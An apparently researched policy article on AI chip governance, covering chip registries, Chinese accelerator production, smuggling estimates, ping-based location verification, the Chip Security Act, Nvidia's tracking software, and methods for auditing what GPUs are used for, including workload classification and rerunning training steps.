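Several proposals would replace such estimates with records of individual chips. Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry in which each chip has a unique identifier and producers, sellers and resellers must report every transfer. Ansari cites a later proposal that combines a registry with technical limits on the chips.

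Registration would naturally start with the packaging company, which handles and tests each finished accelerator. The company would record the chip's identifier, model and first buyer. Makers already give their products serial numbers. Each later owner would report when a chip was sold, moved or scrapped, and an auditor could then compare a company's holdings with the register. The database would be small by commercial standards, with tens of millions of entries for all the accelerators sold so far.

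Keeping the registry accurate after the first sale is harder. An owner can falsely report that a chip is still in its rack, or that it broke, and the registry will be wrong until somebody inspects the site or queries the chip. Companies would also object to a registry that shows their competitors or a foreign government how much computing power they have. A registry limited to the first sale would avoid much of this and still give far more accurate totals than dividing revenue by price. But it would be complete only if Chinese factories took part, and they have no evident reason to.

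### China's own production

Huawei's Ascend chips make up the largest part of Chinese output. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the 910C, which combines two dies. The broker Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department expected 200,000 Ascends in total. Epoch AI estimates about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, together equivalent to 530,000 H100s, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. Nvidia shipped more than five times as much in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

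Some of the disagreement may be about which chips count as Chinese. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had relied on dies from TSMC and imported HBM. The quantities fit this explanation, because Epoch AI's totals for 2024 and 2025 correspond to 1.9 million dies and TSMC supplied an estimated 2 million or more. Huawei could therefore have built nearly all those chips from foreign dies. If it did, its 2025 output is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

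Those factories have to work without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. SMIC, China's leading foundry, uses older machines that need more steps to print the same pattern, and each step can introduce defects. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910B's size. If 40% of them work, the wafer yields 32 good dies, enough for 16 910Cs, which use two dies each. Raising the share to 80% would double the output without any new machines, so a count of wafers or machines is a less accurate measure of China's production than of TSMC's.

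SMIC also makes chips for Cambricon, which sold about 25,000 of its Siyuan 590 in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025. Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 units. If they all ran at the 590's estimated speed, about a quarter of an H100's, they would amount to 130,000 H100-equivalents, though a faster model is on the way. Published figures for the 590's TPP differ, with one at about 4,100 and another at 5,500, so it is unclear whether the chip exceeds BIS's limit of 4,800.

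Memory may now be the tighter limit. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume in late November 2026, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (CNews, 2026) says that Chinese makers had raised the prices of new AI chips by as much as 50% by September as memory became more expensive. The memory maker CXMT announced mass production of a new generation in September, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times, but the products it unveiled were the kind used in phones and laptops, not HBM.

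### Substitution or a lasting gap

Critics of the export controls think their main effect is that China learns to do without American chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers such as DeepSeek compensate with better software and smugglers supply part of the remaining shortfall. Tang and Tran doubt that H200 sales will change China's plans, and cite reports that Beijing made some imports conditional on purchases of domestic chips in a 70:30 ratio. On this view, China wants American chips only until its own factories catch up.

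The Chinese market supports domestic AI chipmakers. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect domestic suppliers to take nearly all of the market. Huawei has also brought forward its Ascend 960DT by three quarters, to early 2027, according to Ma.

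But a large share of a market that is short of chips can still be a small supply. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's biggest for AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would let China buy nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make in 2026.

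Chinese companies are replacing Nvidia in China, but the gap in total computing power remains wide. The controls probably contributed to both. Large-scale production of HBM in China would be the clearest sign that the gap is about to narrow, because better chip designs can't remove the limit set by HBM supply.

Even if the gap persists, substitution makes accelerators harder to count because it moves production from Taiwan to China. TSMC is subject to American rules and has customers that publish their revenue, while Huawei is privately held and SMIC sends BIS no reports. Epoch AI's model was off by 15% on Nvidia's Blackwell shipments, but estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four.

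## Verifying where a chip is

Location verification means confirming where a chip is after the exporter has shipped it, which a count at the factory can't do. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each performed like an H100, their combined performance would be close to that of all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025. In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring location verification.

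### How many chips reach China

Chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Typically a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traces similar routes using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data, and also finds Chinese universities acquiring restricted Nvidia chips.

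Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes. In October 2025 the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in a US case about exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or roughly 1% of the estimated total. Singapore has charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips that went to DeepSeek. US authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported from Nvidia.

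Known smuggling cases only set a minimum. To estimate the total, Epoch AI uses two kinds of evidence: how chips leave the legitimate supply chain, and how many chips sellers in China handle. Every smuggled chip must be both diverted and resold, so each kind of evidence gives its own estimate of the same total. Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a spread of totals.

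The most important number, the share of smuggling that investigators have found, is also the least certain. If they have found half, the true total is twice what they know about, and if they have found a tenth, it is ten times as much. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, built a similar model for 2024. Shortly before CNAS published it, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reported an estimate of 100,000 chips, but different assumptions gave anything from tens of thousands to a million. The figure of 450,000 is probably no better than a rough guide to the scale of smuggling.

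Nvidia used to dispute that chip smuggling was a problem. Its chief executive said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and Marketplace (2025) reported the company's view that building large data centres from smuggled chips wasn't technically or economically feasible.

### How a chip proves its identity

A message from a chip is poor evidence if anyone could have sent it. Attestation deals with this by giving each chip a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The secret key stays inside the chip, while the verifier gets the matching public key from the chip's maker. The exchange has three steps:

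1. The verifier sends the chip a random number, called the challenge.
2. The chip uses its secret key to calculate a signature for that challenge and sends it back, often with details such as its firmware version.
3. The verifier uses the public key to check that the signature fits the challenge.

A toy example shows how someone can check a signature without being able to produce one. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the secret key is 7 and the challenge is 4. The chip calculates 4^7 = 16,384, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder, 16. The verifier calculates 16^3 = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the challenge. Anyone could find the 7 by trial and error, so real systems use keys too large to find this way.

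Because the challenge is new each time, an owner can't record a reply and reuse it later. Recent Nvidia GPUs already have this function, and companies use it commercially. James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, the secret key is in the chip's silicon, where removing it would take highly specialised tools.

### Timing the reply

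Attestation identifies the chip but doesn't locate it. Ping-based verification adds a time measurement. The verifier sets up landmarks, which are servers in known places. A landmark sends the challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

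A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark.

Suppose a buyer has agreed to keep a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in the city gets a reply from it after 6 milliseconds. The chip is at most 600 km away. Apart from small islands in the South China Sea, the nearest part of China is Hainan, about 1,900 km away, so the chip can't be in China. If smugglers had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, the reply would have taken at least 25 milliseconds.

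Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables make detours, routers delay messages and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the accuracy of such methods at 10 to 1,000 km. That is usually enough to identify a region, but it can be too coarse near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip has been moved across the border.

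An owner can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light. Delay can only make a chip look farther from the landmark, so it doesn't help a smuggler make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Kuala Lumpur. Forwarding the challenge through a computer in Malaysia doesn't help either, because the signal still has to travel to Shenzhen and back. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere on Earth, and according to AI Frontiers, such a vague result would itself look suspicious. But an honest owner with a bad connection can also fail the test, so a slow reply is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove smuggling.

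This protection works only for showing that a chip is outside a restricted country. Finding a chip that could be anywhere is harder because the verifier has to estimate its distance from several landmarks, and the owner can distort the estimates by delaying some replies more than others.

The result also depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. Assuming the lower speeds typical of the public internet gives smaller circles on the map, but IAPS warns that an owner could beat those speeds with dark fibre, a private line without congestion or detours. Assuming the full 200 km per millisecond removes that advantage. A determined state could still beat that speed with microwave links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. To allow for those, the verifier would have to assume that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away, and the chip in Kuala Lumpur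 would have to reply within about 12 milliseconds for the verifier to rule out Hainan.

Extracting a chip's secret key defeats the method. A cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could hold a copy of the key and sign every challenge immediately while the real chip worked in Shenzhen, because the timing only locates the key. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler with 10,000 chips has to extract 10,000 keys, unless a flaw exposes many at a time. Tamper resistance therefore matters as much for location verification as it does for usage limits built into the hardware.

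Most smugglers would probably just let the chip stop responding to pings. The verifier then needs a list of the chips that should be responding, which is why IAPS recommends combining the pings with a chip registry. Chips can also stop responding for innocent reasons. If a million exported chips had to respond and 1% were switched off or under repair at any time, 10,000 would not be responding. Investigators would have to look for patterns, such as a single buyer whose 2,000 chips all stopped responding in the same week.

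Setting up the system would be cheap compared with the value of the chips. At $30,000 each, 450,000 smuggled chips would be worth $13.5 billion. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS also gives a figure of less than $1 million over several years, presumably for a smaller network or one that uses existing servers.

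### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, which assesses five kinds of method for checking where a chip is: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. The four criteria were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all of them. The other methods were all inadequate on security, and some were also inadequate on accuracy or verifiability.

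Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, gives one reason why video isn't secure: an owner can stage a video inspection, or use AI to generate the pictures. Among the geolocation methods, the least accurate is the hardest to fake, as IAPS's figures show:

| Method | Typical accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 m | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal, which is often too weak inside a data centre |
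| Nearby networks, such as Wi-Fi or phone masts | 50 to 500 m | Relies on insecure public systems and usually needs an antenna |
| Ping-based | 10 to 1,000 km | Needs secure landmarks close enough to the chips |

The CSET researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings in these simulations.

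A rough calculation makes the result plausible. If a site visit costs $25,000, running 500 landmarks for a year would cost as much as 500 visits. The landmarks could test every connected chip daily, while each visit would show only what was at the site that day.

The ranking holds across all the combinations of costs and smuggling rates that CSET tried. But it depends on the ranges CSET chose being realistic, and nobody has good data on how many chips smugglers divert or how they would react to a new check. Chips per dollar measures relative value, so pings could rank first in every comparison and still miss most smuggled chips. Feldgoise told Tavenner that ping-based verification has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

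CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets the four criteria. It sees inspections as a useful supplement to pings, especially for following up leads. Avellar likewise suggests checking with pings first, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour if something looks wrong. This would suit an agency with few inspectors. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar doubts that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal 2027 would be enough.

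Pings are of little use while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running and connected to reply. To track chips in transit, US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a House version with two colleagues the same month. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, lists the act among the measures in the negotiated defence bill.

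The details below come from the version that Huizenga (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, drafted for the House's defence bill in June. Negotiators may have changed some of them since. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported to, or moved within, a foreign country. Four kinds would count:

- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site
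- regular declarations that all the chips are accounted for, made by an American company, its subsidiary or another body the department considers reliable
- ping-based verification with a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the department finds can show, with significant confidence, that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination

The Act calls the declarations "attestations", but they are statements by a company and don't involve the chip's secret key. A company could make them only if the department found that the company kept continuous and secure control over the chips, including during repair and disposal. An American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia would meet that condition much more easily than a reseller.

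| Step | Deadline | If the bill became law on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | late July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | late September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required | 1 year | end of 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | end of 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms required, if the department wants them | 2 years after that assessment | end of 2030 |

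The 2025 bill had allowed only 180 days. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the longer deadlines and to the word "periodic" in the inspection clause. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first, which is why nuclear inspectors also visit at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and the Commerce Department could address it by requiring surprise visits in its final rule.

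The department would have so much other freedom that an administration could probably set up a weak system if it wanted one. The department could require different mechanisms for different regions or companies. The requirement would apply only as far as it matched the department's own recommendations, whereas the version a House committee passed in March called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The department could also waive the rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

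The June text would also let the department build a strong verification system. The department could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and require anyone who designs, sells or guards the chips to supply the information. This record would amount to the chip registry researchers have proposed, though only for American-controlled chips abroad. The final rule could also require companies to tell BIS when a check fails or when they find signs of tampering.

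The Act covers data-centre chips under 3A090 and similar products, but not gaming cards, CPUs or chips inside the United States. It does not direct the department to require hardware changes, so the first rules would have to rely on software, firmware or inspections.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already sells chips with most of the features that ping-based verification needs, and it has written the software. In December 2025 it announced what became Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that customers can install to monitor their GPUs. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the location feature uses the GPU's confidential computing functions, which protect data during processing and include attestation. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from server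 data and communication delays.

Fleet Intelligence was voluntary at first, and Nvidia wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export compliance programmes. It will require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool, and will continue to check customers' sites after delivery, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. In the announcement, made days before its chief executive testified to Congress, Nvidia referred to "possible smuggling and diversion", a clear change from its 2025 position.

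Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia was shipping about 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month in December, so that total equals only about six weeks of shipments. The new requirement should raise the number considerably, but it leaves out other foreign buyers, including universities. It also makes Nvidia, which profits from the sales, responsible for the checking. A government that relied on the tool would need access to the raw measurements or its own landmarks.

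### Security, trust and feasibility

Critics compare location verification to the Clipper chip, a US government proposal of the 1990s that would have given officials a hidden way to read encrypted messages. Supporters reply that a ping reveals the chip's identity and a rough distance but carries no customer data, and that iPhones already have more intrusive location functions. The chips already have the attestation function, so the main new risk comes from possible flaws in the software that answers the landmarks' pings.

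The bill can't be read as directing the department to require a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area), but it doesn't stop the government from requiring either under another law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, argues that it forbids kill switches, but the wording is weaker than that. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster's original plan, which went further than the present text, would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

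In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator claimed that Nvidia had mature technology to locate its chips and disable them remotely, and referred to American lawmakers' demand for tracking (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace that compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim is to keep America ahead in AI. Customers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Huawei, though Huawei can't yet make enough chips to replace Nvidia's abroad.

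Tracking could also increase sales. A government is more likely to approve exports to a risky country if it can check that the chips stay there, and the June text calls for the Commerce Department to consider looser controls for chips with security mechanisms. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. Without tracking, honest buyers in Southeast Asia may wait a long time for a licence.

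In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster sponsors the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond when asked to confirm the story.

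Working systems provide better evidence. Engineers have demonstrated ping-based verification on H100s using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, and Nvidia now requires some customers to run its own version. The association's word "infeasible" therefore looks wrong. But those customers have mostly cooperated, so neither example tests the method against people trying to fake a chip's location.

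### What a location leaves out

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, because remote users can be anywhere. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would return the same ping in both cases. The Commerce Department issued rules on remote access in November 2026, but enforcing them requires information about customers, which landmarks can't collect.

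A chip in a permitted location can also have a worrying owner. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese ownership. Because their chips are in the United States, they would pass any test of whether they had left the country, and the Chip Security Act wouldn't apply to them.

Avellar therefore treats the user and the use as separate questions. Exporters can search company records for hidden owners and compare a buyer's stated purpose with its known business. A company that claims to design medicines but has no scientists would stand out. These checks work best before a sale, and they reveal little about a genuine cloud company whose customers change every week.

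## Auditing what chips are used for

A chip in a permitted country could be forecasting the weather, answering chatbot users or training a model that its owner should have reported. Without new chips, an auditor can learn a good deal about which it is by checking cloud companies' records, measuring power use and repeating parts of a training run. These methods work fairly well when the operator cooperates, but nobody has yet shown that they work against an operator with the skill and resources to deceive the auditor.

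### Cloud records and customer checks

A cloud company has to bill its customers, so it records which chips each one rented and for how long. It also monitors power and network traffic to keep its machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines which of these records would help a regulator and how easily a customer could falsify them:

| Record | Use to an auditor | Can the customer falsify it? |
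|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, IP address | Identifying the customer | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Upper limit on computation | Hardly at all |
| Power, traffic between machines | Kind of work | Partly, probably with a loss of speed |
| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | Kind of work | Partly, probably with a loss of speed |
| Code, data and settings | What the customer ran | Providers normally can't see these |

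The rental record alone can rule some things out. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds:

10,000 × 989 trillion × 5.18 million ≈ 5.1 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a customer's chip-hours allow just over 5 × 10^25 operations at the peak 16-bit rate. The customer can't have trained a model with 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, but could easily have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25. In 8-bit arithmetic the limit doubles to just over 10^26, though no real run sustains the peak rate. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at any code, and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 10^25 operations take about 7 million H100-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come after about 3.5 million.

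The network layout also helps, because tens of thousands of accelerators joined by fast links suggest large-scale training much more strongly than the same number rented in small, separate groups. But a customer can divide its work among several providers to avoid scrutiny, so that each provider sees only its own part. A company that owns its data centre has no outside provider to keep records on it.

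Identity checks matter most for remote use from restricted countries. A provider can see a user's IP address, time zone and device language, but a careful user can fake all three. Ownership is harder to disguise. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banks, which may commission intelligence reports on a risky customer and on the people who ultimately control it. These checks are practical because few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. They would probably expose a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but could easily miss an independent Singaporean firm that quietly lets a Chinese laboratory use its account.

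### How training differs from other work

Workload classification uses signals such as power use and network traffic to infer what kind of program a chip is running. In a large training run, thousands of chips stay steadily busy for weeks, exchanging data with each other in a regular pattern but sending little to the internet. The load on a chatbot service rises and falls with user demand, and text constantly flows in and out.

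Scientific computing is harder to distinguish from AI work by power use alone, because a climate simulation can also keep a cluster busy for weeks. Ansari found no published study measuring how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Matrix engine use is a better clue, because multiply-accumulates make up an unusually large share of the instructions in AI work.

Training runs also produce a repeating pattern in a chip's power draw. During the forward and backward passes, the matrix engines are busy and the chip draws a lot of current. The program then adjusts the weights in the optimizer update, a step that inference doesn't have. The update moves a lot of data for very little arithmetic, so the matrix engines wait for memory and the current dips until the next training step begins.

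In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it was not trained on. They found that the weight update was the clearest sign of training. The probe is extra equipment, but an auditor can attach it without altering the chip.

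### What the 95% result measured

Policy papers often cite an accuracy of 95% on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. The experiment did not test accuracy in identifying AI training, although Ansari describes the result that way.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran and labelled 3,430 jobs on a system with 448 Nvidia V100 GPUs. The jobs trained 26 versions of ten well-known neural networks. Seven sensor readings tracked each GPU's activity, memory, temperature and power, and the task was to identify the network from these recordings. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) raised the accuracy from 90% to just over 95% by dividing each recording into windows and using the average or the spread of the readings within each window.

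Every job was AI training, so the result can't show whether a classifier could distinguish training from inference or from a weather model. The test may also have been too easy. Many jobs used several GPUs, each with its own recording, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have split the 19,481 recordings randomly between training and test sets rather than keeping each job's recordings together. The classifier could then have been trained on one GPU's recording and tested on a near-copy from the same job.

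The experiment also assumed cooperation, since the researchers ran the jobs themselves and had no reason to disguise them. Commercial clouds have more varied hardware and software, and *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate might be too high for them. If a provider checked 10,000 jobs, of which ten were reportable, a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 500 of them.

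### Tests with disguised training

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports a test much closer to what a regulator needs. The test used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, sampled once a second on nine GPU models. Its 1,404 runs included training, inference, simulations, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier using these readings distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. Its accuracy averaged 92% on kinds of workload it had not been trained on, mostly disguised training, but was below 50% on the hardest disguise.

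The readings pass through software on the machine. A customer who rents from an honest cloud company can't easily change them, but a dishonest owner could report false ones. An external probe avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested theirs on disguised training. The probe caught nearly all of this training, apart from one method that required an additional detection rule. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even one that escaped detection would be expensive.

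*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tests a monitor that checks whether a GPU is doing the work its operator declared. The verifier records the GPU's supply current during the declared work, and the monitor later flags anything that looks different. The verifier needs no examples of forbidden work and doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise it. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though a verifier could concentrate on alarms that many GPUs raise at once.

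The monitor's accuracy depends on the original recording. When Kimpson left idle periods out of it, the monitor raised false alarms almost constantly on an idle GPU, which any verifier would notice. But if the recording secretly included training, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of a fault. The model in these tests had only 168 million weights, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted the disguise to the detector. How such methods would perform across a large cluster with a hostile owner is still unknown.

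### Rerunning part of a training run

Power readings can reveal that a chip was training, but not which model or on what data. To check a developer's account of a training run, an auditor can repeat part of the run. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimizer's running averages, and logs the settings, random seeds and order of the data. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the logged steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

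Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed an inspection system around this idea. Each chip would occasionally save a hash of the weights in its memory, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights do. The developer would have to provide a log of the training that produced those weights. The developer and the inspectors would then rerun samples from the log on a cluster that both trusted and that was disconnected from the internet, so the inspectors would never see the raw data. Shavit calculated that 771 inspections a year across 100,000 chips would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within a month. The hashes would require new firmware, but the reruns would not. Shavit left open how to stop a developer from forging a log that passes the test.

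The auditor must choose the steps after the developer has committed to the records, or the developer could correct just those steps. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, follow this order and give the odds of catching a violation. If a run has N steps, k of them false, and the auditor checks s at random,

chance of catching at least one = 1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. With 200 steps and ten checks, the chance is 5% for one false step and 41% for ten. Finding one of ten false steps with 90% probability takes 41 checks.

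Rerunning a sample of training steps is better at catching large falsifications than small ones. If an auditor reruns a random 1% of the steps in a long run, they will miss all of ten altered steps about 90% of the time, but will almost never miss all of a thousand. Sampling therefore suits rules about total computation, because a developer who greatly understated it would have to falsify much of the log. It is much less suited to finding hidden backdoors, since a few training examples can be enough to plant one.

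Xia and colleagues tested their system on fine-tuning. In separate experiments, they reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They also tried to shorten audits by first checking steps with unusual losses or weight changes. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but added 38% when the false steps didn't look unusual. These runs were short and trained only small matrices added to a finished model.

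Storing checkpoints becomes a burden for a frontier model. A full checkpoint of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 8 terabytes at 12 bytes per weight. Saving one every 100 steps over 235,000 steps would take 19 petabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps would take a tenth of that, but the auditor might then have to rerun up to 1,000 steps to check a single step.

A rerun also can't reveal a run that the developer never declared. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest accounting for all of a data centre's chip-hours and checking that too few are left unexplained to allow a violation. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the auditor can confirm how 18 million were used, the other 3.6 million would allow about 5 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation, half the EU threshold. Staff may know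 how those hours were used. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews partly because they need no new technology, though their success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

### Why honest reruns disagree

Two honest runs of the same program can give different weights, because a computer rounds after every addition and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in FP16, with a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1:

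(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65,503. At that size FP16 can represent only every 32nd whole number, so the chip rounds the result back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. A GPU splits a long sum among many circuits and then combines the parts, and different models of GPU split it differently.

Matrix engines usually add in FP32, which keeps most of these differences tiny. But the program then rounds the sums to a shorter format. BF16 has no value between 1 and 1.0078, and the rounding boundary is at about 1.0039. If one chip's sum falls just below that boundary and the other's just above it, a difference in the seventh decimal place grows to almost 1%. In FP4, an equally small difference can determine whether a sum rounds to 4 or 6. The changed value enters the next multiplication, and the two runs diverge. With stochastic rounding,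 which is part of Nvidia's 4-bit recipe, the auditor must also reproduce every random choice.

Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two Nvidia GPUs. The A100 returned 0.0020, the correct answer, and the L40S returned 0. They chose extreme numbers to expose the problem. They report that the two chips' tensor cores have the same structure, so software may explain part of the difference. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) measured the error in longer reruns on different devices and found that it grew with the number of layers and steps. In BF16, the error stayed small enough for a useful check of training, but for inference it was so large that cheating could go undetected within the permitted margin.

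A tolerance is the simplest remedy, but it always leaves such a margin. The auditor can avoid the margin by using the same model of chip, along with software that fixes the order of the sums. *DiFR* (2025), which deals with inference, notes that the results then match exactly, but that comparisons across different hardware still need a statistical test.

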